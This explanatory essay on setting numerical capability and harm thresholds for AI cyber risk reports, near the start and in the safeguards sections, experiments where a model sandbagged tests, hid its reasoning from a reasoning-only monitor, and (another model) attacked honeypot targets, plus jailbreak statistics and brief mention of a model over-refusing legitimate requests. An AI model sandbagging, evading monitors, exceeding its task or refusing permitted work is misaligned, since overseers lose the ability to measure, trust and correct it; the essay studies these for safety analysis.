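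All these calculations assume that the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. A long series of failures may therefore be weaker evidence of inability than the formula implies. Astra was following instructions, however, so these results aren't evidence that it held back in its cyber tests.

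### Runs and targets

Repeated runs on one target don't show how many other targets the model could exploit. If a criterion refers to "many hardened systems", evaluators have to sample systems as well as runs. Two hundred runs against one browser would measure the model's success rate on that browser precisely, but ten runs against each of 20 products would be far more useful for judging whether the model meets the criterion.

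Astra's results on Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber cover different targets. Ten successes on 22 challenges give an interval of about 24 to 68 percent, and 86 on 226 give about 32 to 45 percent. But these intervals apply to a wider group of systems only if the evaluators picked their targets at random from that group. Companies that build tests usually choose targets because they are interesting, available or convenient, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that.

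A developer could instead list the 500 products that critical organisations depend on most and draw the test targets from that list at random. Even with only two targets, if the model exploited both, the evaluator could conclude with 95 percent confidence that it can exploit at least 22 percent of the list (√0.05 ≈ 0.22), or about 110 products, which most people would call "many". Outsiders can't draw the same conclusion from the two successes that OpenAI's experts reported, because the company didn't explain how the experts chose the products.

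### Two burdens of proof

Under a proof rule, a developer applies the safeguards for a capability threshold once the evidence shows that a model has crossed it. Under a precaution rule, the developer applies them once the evidence can't rule out that the model has crossed it. These safeguards may or may not delay the release.

Confidence intervals make the difference between the two rules exact. A developer using the proof rule acts when the whole interval is above the cut-off, and one using the precaution rule acts when any part of it is. If the cut-off is 50 percent, the intervals for three successes in ten and for six in ten both extend above and below it, so a developer with either result would act under the precaution rule but not under the proof rule. In both cases the burden of proof determines whether the developer acts, even though one has twice as many successes.

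The two rules also give developers opposite incentives. Under the proof rule, a developer benefits from testing less, because a small sample rarely proves anything. Under the precaution rule, a developer that has run no tests must assume the worst, and only more testing can change that assumption. Developers usually control how much testing is done, so these incentives are a strong argument for the precaution rule.

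OpenAI's framework requires different amounts of evidence for different steps:

| Evidence about the model | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|
| It has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold | Tests it |
| It "appears likely" to cross a threshold | Starts work on safeguards |
| It has reached Critical, or forecasts say it will | Adds safeguards during development |
| The Safety Advisory Group determines that it has crossed | Applies and assesses the safeguards for that level |

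This progression is sensible because testing is less disruptive than stopping a project. But OpenAI doesn't attach a probability to any of the phrases, so "plausible" could mean 1 percent or 20 percent.

### How OpenAI moved towards precaution

In December 2025, after the sharp rise in its models' capture-the-flag scores, OpenAI announced that it was planning "as though each new model could reach" the High level. Fouad Matin of OpenAI sounded less alarmed in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), where he said that prolonged brute-force attacks would be caught "pretty easily" in any defended environment.

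On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the company's first launch at that level. OpenAI applied the High safeguards without claiming to have proved that the model had crossed the threshold. If the rule had required safeguards only after such proof, OpenAI could have released the model without them on the same evidence.

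OpenAI used both burdens of proof for Astra. On 7 August, doubt was enough for OpenAI to start isolating test environments, restricting network access and encrypting the model's weights. On 18 August, it was still referring to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for its verdict on 1 September, Astra would have spent three and a half weeks in development without these protections.

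A precautionary label hides what the developer knows. "High" can mean that a model has demonstrated the capability or that the tests were inconclusive, so two models with the same rating may have different evidence behind them. OpenAI avoided this problem with Astra by announcing when the basis for its rating changed. Developers could routinely publish both the level they apply and the level the model has demonstrated.

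### The cost of each mistake

A developer can miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm about a model below the threshold. A missed model may reach attackers before anyone notices the error, and the developer can't recall published weights.

False alarms also have downsides. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Filters refuse some legitimate security work, and a delayed release leaves defenders without a tool that could have found flaws in their software. A false alarm at the Critical level can be especially disruptive, because OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

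The burden of proof depends on the relative size of these losses. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *M* the loss from missing it and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Doing nothing has an expected loss of *pM*, and acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*. The developer should act when *pM* is the larger of the two, which happens when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

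If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should act when *p* is above 50 percent, the "more likely than not" rule. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when *p* is above 10 percent. The expert panel imagined earlier gave one model a 45 percent chance of having crossed and another a 5 percent chance. Under the 10 percent rule, the developer would act on the first model but not the second.

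This calculation assumes that the safeguards work perfectly and that someone can estimate *M*, which is very uncertain for a severe cyberattack. Even so, it shows why "more likely than not" is hard to defend for severe harms, because a developer using that cut-off would have to believe that a dangerous release does no more harm than an unnecessary delay.

### Safety margins and early warnings

A safety margin is a gap between the level the developer considers dangerous and the result at which it acts. Suppose a model is dangerous if it succeeds half the time and harmless if it succeeds a fifth of the time. The obvious pass mark for ten runs is five successes, but three might be better:

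| The developer acts after | Chance of missing the dangerous model | Chance of flagging the harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 successes in 10 runs | 38% | 3% |
| 3 successes in 10 runs | 5% | 32% |
| 18 successes in 50 runs | 2% | 1% |

Lowering the mark from five to three makes misses much rarer and false alarms much more common. Only more runs reduce both errors. OpenAI says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning that most of the models they flag are dangerous and that they catch most of the dangerous ones. It would have to choose between the two if it used only ten runs.

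A margin should also allow for capabilities the test failed to reveal. In biology, OpenAI does this numerically by counting refusals as successes. It has published no equivalent for cyber, such as adding a fixed amount to every score to account for attackers' future improvements.

An early-warning level gives the developer time to prepare. If safeguards take three months to build and the length of tasks a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, the warning should come at about 64 percent of the threshold (2^(−3/4.7) ≈ 0.64). If safeguards take six months, it should come at about 41 percent. These figures hold only if progress is steady, and scores on OpenAI's capture-the-flag suite jumped from 27 to 76 percent in three months. A developer with a warning at 50 percent on that suite and a threshold at 70 percent would have received no useful notice.

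More frequent tests help with such jumps. In its 2023 draft, OpenAI planned to repeat its tests whenever effective computing power, a measure that also counts more efficient methods, more than doubled. In one of the draft's scenarios, a new prompting technique leads staff to forecast that a model will reach Critical cyber capability within six months, and the company stops training that model until safeguards are sufficient, even though no existing model has crossed the threshold.

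A High rating can serve as an early warning of Critical, but the warning is useful only if the developer has decided in advance how to respond to it. OpenAI had almost seven months between its first High rating in February and its first Critical rating in September, but it didn't use all of that time well. In 2025, it had said it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. According to Constantin, it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, two weeks before it rated Astra Critical.

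### The objection from false precision

Critics of numerical thresholds can object that a sharp cut-off looks more exact than the knowledge behind it. For example, OpenAI's figure of 36.4 percent for unpublished lab protocols is given to a tenth of a percentage point, but it estimates the 80th percentile of expert scores from only 12 experts. If OpenAI had drawn them at random, there would be about a 7 percent chance that all 12 would score below the true 80th percentile (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). A 91 percent confidence interval for that percentile would run from the sixth-highest score to the highest.

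The objection to the decimal point is right, but it is no reason to prefer words. A panel that decides whether a model can exploit "many" systems has the same few runs and the same uncertainty. Readers can calculate the size of that uncertainty from a number, as they can for the 12 experts, but not from a verdict in words.

More data can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. After ten thousand runs, an evaluator would know a model's score on old browser flaws almost exactly but might still know little about its ability to find new ones, so assessors would need to be free to overrule the score.

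A developer can also reduce false precision by sorting results into three zones instead of two. The developer treats the model as safe at that level if the whole confidence interval is below the cut-off, and treats the threshold as crossed if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the cut-off, the developer applies the safeguards provisionally and runs more tests, much as OpenAI did with Astra in August. The developer needs to fix the number of extra runs beforehand, or it could keep testing until the interval happened to fall on the side it preferred.

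## Estimating harm instead of capability

Even a precise test score isn't enough to estimate how much damage a model's release will cause, because the damage also depends on how long potential victims stay vulnerable. Suppose a model can produce a working exploit within a day of a patch being published. If organisations install patches within hours, few will still be exposed when the exploit is ready. If they take a month, attackers have about four weeks to use it. A hospital running old software that nobody patches any more stays exposed indefinitely.

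The damage also depends on who wants to attack. A model that is good at breaking into company networks does more harm when hundreds of criminal groups can use it than when the police have just broken up most of them.

A capability threshold leaves all this out, so it can be wrong in either direction. Koessler and colleagues think developers mostly ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom ask how likely that is. The threshold can then be too strict, for example if attackers can't get the model or defences have improved. A model below the threshold can also do a lot of harm if many attackers use it on weak targets. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, so the developer has to estimate it.

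### The harm formula

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the harm from each kind of attack into four factors. Adding up the results for all the scenarios gives the total:

Expected yearly harm = sum over scenarios of (attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success)

The uplift is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. The table shows the calculation for one scenario, using invented numbers.

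| | Without the model | With the model | With the model, lower success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $200 million | $900 million | $540 million |
| Harm added by the model | – | $700 million | $340 million |

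If the developer tolerates $500 million in added harm, the model in the middle column is over the limit and the one in the last column is under it. They differ only in the share of attackers' attempts that succeed, which is 2 percent for the first and 1.2 percent for the second. Added harm reaches the limit at a success rate of about 1.56 percent, or 14 successes in 900 attempts.

Nobody could measure the success rate that precisely before a release, and it would be hard even afterwards. If the true rate were 2 percent, the developer would need to observe about 3,800 attempts before a 95 percent confidence interval excluded 1.56 percent. At 900 attempts a year, that would take more than four years.

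The developer can still use the calculation to see how much each factor adds to the harm, which the test score doesn't show. In the middle column, expected harm is 4.5 times as high as without the model. More groups and more attempts each multiply it by 1.5, and the higher success rate doubles it. If faster patching kept the success rate at 1 percent, the same model would add only $250 million to expected harm.

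Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms because a ratio can mislead. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. If a kind of attack now costs $2 million a year, multiplying that cost by 4.5 adds only $7 million a year.

The developer also has to decide which other models to count when estimating harm "without the model." If attackers already have a rival's model that has raised yearly harm to $800 million, a new model that raises it to $900 million adds only $100 million, which is well within the tolerance. Koessler and colleagues are especially worried about counting models that competitors are expected to release but haven't yet. Each company could then justify releasing a dangerous model by predicting that the others will do the same.

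### What an average hides

An average added loss of $700 million a year could mean 14 more attacks a year that cost $50 million each, or a 1 percent chance each year of a single attack that costs $70 billion. Insurers and governments could absorb the first far more easily. In the second case, 99 years out of 100 would pass without any added loss, so a developer could easily conclude from experience that the release had been harmless.

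A limit on the chance of a very large loss distinguishes the two cases. The numerical risk threshold given earlier as an example allows a release to raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by at most 0.1 percentage points. The rare disaster raises that probability by one percentage point, ten times the limit, while the 14 smaller attacks don't change it.

xAI defined a catastrophic event as one with over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) used this definition to decide which requests needed the most caution, namely those with a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of causing such an event through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. This limit gives the size of the harm in numbers but describes how likely it has to be only as "non-trivial".

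A few months later, in December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced this definition with the one in Californian law, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The Californian definition mainly covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight", so an attack that a criminal group directed closely might not count, even if it caused a billion dollars in damage.

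xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, has neither figure. xAI now says it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm, which is what a risk threshold requires. But it gives no numerical limit for either, and its final decision reflects "an overall judgment".

Other industries often limit several sizes of loss at once. Regulators can draw a curve that sets the maximum yearly frequency of accidents for each number of deaths, so that deadlier accidents have to be rarer. A developer could do the same with financial losses, for example by allowing a release to add at most 1 percentage point to the probability of losses over $100 million, 0.1 points for losses over $1 billion and 0.01 points for losses over $10 billion.

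There is no standard limit on how likely a deadly accident may be. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A developer that copied its limit from another industry could therefore choose from figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

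Limits on rare losses also require more data than averages do. In the worked example, the model leads to 14 more successful attacks a year, so to stay within the 0.1-point limit, no more than about one successful attack in 14,000 could cost over $1 billion. No developer has records of 14,000 comparable attacks, so developers would have to estimate that share from a handful of disasters and expert opinion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own work. They asked for estimates of average damage with a range around them, but people find it hard to account for extreme events intuitively. They suggest modelling those events separately.

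### A Bayesian network for phishing

The formula treats the chance of success as one number, although many things affect it. A Bayesian network breaks that chance into separate factors and records how they influence one another. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrate the method with phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to do something such as reveal a password or open a harmful file. Their diagram links whether an employee opens a malicious email to factors such as the AI's command of language and the company's email filter. It is only a sketch, and their text doesn't work through any probabilities for it.

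A smaller network with three variables is enough to show the steps. The variables are the quality of the message, whether it gets past the filter, and whether the employee clicks. Each has a fixed set of possible states. For example, the quality of a message is either expert-level or ordinary.

Links between the variables show which ones influence others. Message quality has links to both the filter and the click, because a better message is more likely to get past the filter and to fool the employee. The filter also has a link to the click, because an employee can't click on a message that was blocked.

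Each variable then needs probabilities for every combination of the variables that influence it:

| Message quality | Share of messages | Gets past the filter | Employee clicks, if it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level | 30% | 50% | 54% |
| Ordinary | 70% | 20% | 12% |

The first two columns of percentages are invented. The click rates come from an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, cited by Jackson and colleagues. Fully automated AI phishing got 54 percent of recipients to click, about as many as human experts did, while traditional phishing messages got 12 percent.

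Multiplying across each row and adding the two results gives the overall chance of a click: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.12, or about 9.8 percent. Averaging each column first and then multiplying the averages gives only 7.1 percent, because it leaves out the fact that the messages most likely to get past the filter are also the most convincing.

When new evidence arrives, the network updates the probabilities. If a newly released model raises the share of expert-level messages from 30 to 80 percent, the chance of a click rises to about 22 percent. Updating also works backwards. In the original network, if an employee has clicked, the probability that the message was expert-level rises from 30 to 83 percent (0.081 ÷ 0.0978). This could help investigators work out how attackers are using AI.

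The same calculation can include better defences. Jackson and colleagues report that in Heiding and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25 percent of phishing messages with no false alarms. If a company's filter caught the same share of messages of either quality, the chance of a click would fall to about 1.3 percent, even with 80 percent of messages at expert level. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because real attackers would adapt their messages to the filter. But it shows how a more capable attacker can do less harm than a weaker one did before defences improved.

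Phishing is a favourable case for the method because it is common and researchers can run experiments on it, but the evidence is still hard to interpret. An industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020, but the count doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products, and that there is no standard method for turning a model's test results into probabilities. Most release thresholds concern zero-day exploits against hardened systems, for which there would be much less evidence to put in the table.

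### Nine kinds of attack, in numbers

Murray and colleagues have gone furthest in filling in such a model for cyberattacks. They built a separate network for each of nine scenarios. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

For each scenario, they first modelled a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. They estimated the four factors from police reports, case studies and data published by security companies, mostly from the previous two or three years. An expert reviewed each model. To estimate the chance of success, they divided the attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods into 14 tactics. An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does, so they multiplied together the chances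 of success at each stage.

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's stages makes the result sensitive to small changes in each one. An attack with ten stages, each with an 80 percent chance of success, works about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). If AI raises each stage to 90 percent, the attack works about 35 percent of the time. An expert who overestimates each stage's chance of success by ten points would produce the same threefold increase, even if AI had no effect.

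Murray and colleagues then connected AI capability to the four factors, using scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for finding them. Experts considered the hardest task an AI system could complete and estimated how each factor would change if attackers had that system. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. After discussing their answers, the experts gave a second set.

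The estimates took so much work that human experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. It has ten uncertain factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the estimates in the roles of five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the estimates for implausible values.

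Finally, a computer repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges and calculated the yearly loss each time. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible losses as well as an average.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased expected harm. Expected harm was considerably higher still for a hypothetical system that could complete every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help amateurs more than experts, or the reverse. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. A developer that tests only whether a model makes attacks more likely to succeed could therefore miss a large part of the harm.

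The two exceptions were espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies, where expected harm fell. For espionage, small reductions in several factors multiplied into a large one. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That may be true, but Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original ones, which removed some of the very high losses and so lowered the average. At least part of the apparent benefit to defenders probably comes from the method itself.

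The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between human and simulated experts. Their probability estimates differed by only 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high. If the same is true of the other eight scenarios, their results are much too low.

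Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the results support that advice. A developer with a $500 million tolerance could easily get opposite answers from the two groups of experts. The nine scenarios also don't add up to the total risk from cyberattacks, because the team often had to define them narrowly to estimate them well. And the models don't include defenders' reactions to AI-assisted attacks or the effect of a developer's safeguards.

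The capability scale also needs replacing because the strongest models have since saturated Cybench. Switching to a harder test would mean asking the experts again.

### From a tolerated loss to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues argue for using harm estimates despite these problems, but mainly to set capability thresholds. To derive a threshold from the amount of harm it will tolerate, a developer needs a model of how the capability leads to harm. The release decision depends mostly on the capability threshold, because testers can measure capability much more reliably than harm.

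In the worked example, the $500 million tolerance corresponded to a success rate of 1.56 percent. If experts believe that a model scoring 40 percent on a certain cyber range would let real attackers succeed at about that 1.56 percent rate, the developer sets its capability threshold at a score of 40 percent. Anyone who thinks the threshold is wrong can object to a specific step, such as the link between the score and the success rate.

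A threshold derived this way needs updating when the harm estimate changes, even if the models don't. If the number of criminal groups doubled from 300 to 600, the tolerance would correspond to a success rate of only 0.78 percent, and a cut-off of 40 percent would be too lenient. A developer that set its capability threshold without estimating harm would have no such reason to reconsider it.

Koessler and colleagues also argue that a developer can express the harm from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, and so put its safety effort where it prevents the most harm. They add that setting the tolerance in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

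The company still has an incentive to produce a low estimate. If it lowered each of the four factors in the middle column of the worked example by 10 percent, expected harm would fall from $900 million to about $590 million (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The added harm would be $390 million, and the model would pass. No single change would look suspicious. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different parts of the risk. Assessors who see only one factor would find it harder to steer the total towards a particular result.

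The scope of the tolerance matters as much as its size. Koessler and colleagues cite US rocket launches, for which regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. When regulators combined the three, they set the overall limit at 100 in a million, roughly the sum. A developer that applied an overall tolerance of $500 million in full to each of nine cyber scenarios could end up accepting $4.5 billion in added harm.

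Someone also has to decide how much risk to tolerate. Regulators in other fields have looked at the risks people accept in daily life, copied other industries, or weighed costs against benefits. The maritime industry used aviation data to work out how much benefit justifies a given risk of death, and measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would work poorly as a measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the tolerance, because the public bears the losses.

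Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want them to inform decisions but not determine them. For example, if an estimate exceeds the tolerance, the company could have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests with outside evaluators. It could also keep a capability threshold despite an unfavourable estimate if it has good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability is very beneficial. This flexibility is reasonable given how unreliable the estimates are, but it gives companies back some of the discretion that a fixed tolerance was supposed to remove.

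### Are the estimates just guesses?

The main objection to estimating harm is that the data are too thin. Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. Ransom payments and costs can change drastically from one year to the next. The experts who fill the gaps aren't always careful. One of the nine in the ransomware study estimated one factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently having ignored the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Critics can argue that if the inputs are guesses, multiplying them produces another guess, even if it looks more impressive.

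Asking experts how sure they are doesn't fully solve the problem. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely the experts followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average was 0.38, and one expert scored 0.08.

Defenders of quantitative estimates reply that a verdict in words relies on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. A company that calls the risk of releasing a model "low" must believe something about how many attackers would use it, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. If two of its experts disagree, they may never discover that one is worried about more attackers and the other about larger losses, but they can find exactly where they differ if they put a number on each guess.

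Numerical estimates are also useful because researchers can check them against later results. Jackson and colleagues report that in an earlier model of AI's effect on cyberattacks, AI matched human phishing experts, at a click rate of 30 percent, only under optimistic assumptions about AI progress. Heiding and colleagues later measured a click rate of 54 percent. Researchers could then see how much too low the earlier assumptions were. They would have learned less from a prediction that AI would make phishing "significantly" more effective.

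Using numbers also lets a developer see which guesses matter. Suppose the developer in the worked example is unsure about three inputs. The table shows how the added harm changes as each one varies over its plausible range while the others stay the same. The ranges are again invented.

| Uncertain input | Plausible range | Added yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1–3% | $250 million–$1.15 billion |
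| Attempts per group | 2–4 | $400 million–$1 billion |
| Criminal groups | 250–400 | $550 million–$1 billion |

Changing only the estimated number of groups can't bring the added harm below the $500 million tolerance, so better information about that number would be of little use unless the other estimates changed. The chance of success has the largest effect, and the developer can learn something about it by running more realistic tests. A panel discussing whether the risk is "low" would have trouble working out that this is the estimate to improve.

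However, if all three inputs are uncertain, the added harm could be anywhere from $50 million to $2.2 billion. The developer then cannot reach a verdict, and publishing $700 million as if it were one would be misleading. The developer should publish the whole range and decide beforehand what to do if the tolerance falls inside it.

The reply about hidden guesses works well against Google DeepMind's threshold, which refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", because nobody can apply those words without estimating harm. It is weaker against a threshold about exploiting zero-days in hardened systems. Setting that threshold required a guess that the ability would be dangerous, but an assessor can test whether a model has the ability without knowing how many criminal groups there are.

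Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers have used Bayesian networks for ship collisions and chemical accidents, which are also rare. But attackers, unlike ships and chemicals, adapt to safety measures. Engineers also know roughly what a collision looks like. Murray and colleagues say their method can't handle entirely new kinds of attack made possible by AI, because nobody can estimate the steps of an attack that nobody has thought of. Even if an attack is foreseeable, when nobody attempts it today the number of attackers without AI is zero, so experts have no existing figure to adjust.

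OpenAI's Critical threshold is partly about novel attacks of this kind. A harm estimate is therefore most useful for familiar crimes such as phishing and ransomware, where a model mainly makes existing attacks more frequent or more successful. For new attacks on hardened systems, a developer has better evidence about what its model can do than about how much damage would follow, so it has good reason to keep a capability threshold for these attacks even if it also sets a tolerance for harm.

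## From a crossed threshold to a release decision

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer usually has to add safeguards, and whether it can release the model depends on the risk that remains. A strong model with good safeguards may do less damage than a weaker one that anyone can misuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on which safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them.

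After rating GPT-6 Astra Critical, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The company's public summary describes the safeguards in some detail but doesn't put a number on the remaining risk.

### Two ways Astra could cause harm

OpenAI considered two threat pathways. A malicious user could get Astra to develop exploits or carry out an attack, or Astra could take a harmful, unauthorised action itself. For misuse, the company examined three disasters: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial controls, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions. It assessed whether Astra would reduce the skill, time, money or effort that small groups and well-funded groups would need to cause each one.

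A user who tries to misuse Astra faces several layers of protection. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and for accounts that look risky it can switch on a stricter setting in which the model also refuses most dual-use work. In higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and pause the answer if it seems to be turning harmful, while a second check determines whether to block it. In every conversation, a fast classifier picks out messages about cybersecurity and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which blocks answers that break the rules. OpenAI can also restrict or ban the account. Attackers may split their work into harmless-looking steps across several accounts, so OpenAI says it assesses whole operations as well as single requests.

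These layers help less when an honest user gives Astra an ordinary task and the model exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's main protection here is alignment, training the model to act as its developers and users intend. To test this, OpenAI placed "honeypots", or bait targets, around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. It reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the bait in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

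OpenAI also runs a monitor that reads Astra's written reasoning and its actions, and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs at the same time as the model, so some harm could happen before it acts. It doesn't cover one of OpenAI's programming interfaces. For some requests through another interface, it can raise an alert but can't automatically stop the conversation.

One experiment shows why the monitor needs to see actions. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the bait and told it that a monitor was reading only its reasoning. Astra then wrote down much less of its reasoning, and that monitor missed attacks it would otherwise have caught. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. But attacking a bait server is obviously suspicious, and an unauthorised action that looks like normal work would be harder to spot.

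### What the 91.5 percent figure measures

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other AI models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, which explains part of Sol's lower score. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so it is less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise one attacker's style.

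The other 8.5 percent of attempts got through. If attempts were independent, an attacker making ten would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). OpenAI gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 88.4 to 94.4 percent for the refusal rate, so the chance could be from 44 to 71 percent. For Sol, the chance would be over 99 percent. Astra is a large improvement over Sol, but less so against an attacker who keeps trying.

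Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Astra may refuse the tenth version of a request for the same reason it refused the first nine, or the attacker may learn from each refusal. OpenAI ran a second test in which the attacker adapted over several turns, and Astra got credit only if it withstood all of a given number of attacks. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. The second test is more useful for a release decision because persistent attackers are the main concern.

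Neither test included the classifiers, monitors or account bans, so the 59 percent isn't an attacker's chance of success against the product. If a monitor blocked 90 percent of the answers that the model should have refused, 0.85 percent of attempts would succeed, and the chance of at least one success would be about 8 percent after ten attempts and 57 percent after 100. If OpenAI also closed each account after three attempts, an attacker would need about 40 accounts on average to succeed once.

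This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the monitor. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures less likely.

A refusal rate also doesn't show how useful the model's answers are when it fails to refuse. Some jailbreaks make the model less capable, so an attacker may get an answer but no working exploit. For its red-teaming, OpenAI asked four private companies to act as attackers and look for jailbreaks that unlocked prohibited requests while leaving the model's skills largely intact. It let them see which layer had blocked each attempt. The companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria.

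OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. One part of the search took computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on a single A100 chip, or nearly 23 years. OpenAI expects any model of this kind to have some jailbreaks that work on many different requests, so it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. The goal is reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't show how much time or money a skilled outsider would need to find one.

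### A safeguard standard in numbers

A developer can raise a refusal rate by making its model refuse more of everything. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, refused 87.5 percent of the cyber jailbreaks, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well. The models' ranking can also change with the test. On cyber conversations from ordinary use, Astra's average safety score was 0.970 out of 1, slightly lower than Sol's 0.983.

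A quantitative standard for safeguards would therefore have to specify much more than a refusal rate:

| Item | The 91.5 percent test | Example of a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in place | The model's own refusals | Every layer that public users will face |
| Attackers | A fixed set of prompts aimed at earlier models | Ten experts who adapt to each refusal |
| Effort allowed | No budget for repeated attempts | 500 hours and 50 accounts per expert |
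| What counts as a failure | Unsafe help | A working exploit for a hardened target |
| Pass mark | None stated | No failures within the budget |
| Legitimate work | Measured separately | At least 95 percent of ordinary security requests completed |
| Repeat tests | Not part of the result | After each model update or serious new jailbreak |

The example sets a limit on effort because a limit on the success rate per attempt could make weak safeguards look strong. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an automated attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through. Evaluators would also need about 3,000 consecutive failed attempts to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below one in 1,000.

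### From blocked requests to remaining harm

In the earlier invented example, releasing the model without safeguards adds $700 million a year in expected harm, and the developer tolerates $500 million. If safeguards stop 60 percent of the added harm, $280 million remains, so the developer can release the model. Stopping 29 percent would have been just enough to get below the $500 million limit.

The $700 million estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of $50 million to $2.2 billion. Safeguards that stop 60 percent would leave $20 million to $880 million, and the upper end is still above the tolerance. Staying within the tolerance even at $2.2 billion would require safeguards that stop about 77 percent.

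The share of harm that safeguards prevent can be much lower than the share of requests they block. If the most skilled tenth of criminal groups cause 40 percent of the harm, and safeguards stop every group except those, then the safeguards stop 90 percent of the groups but prevent only 60 percent of the harm. A developer that reports only its refusal rate makes the residual risk look smaller than it is.

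### One model, two sets of safeguards

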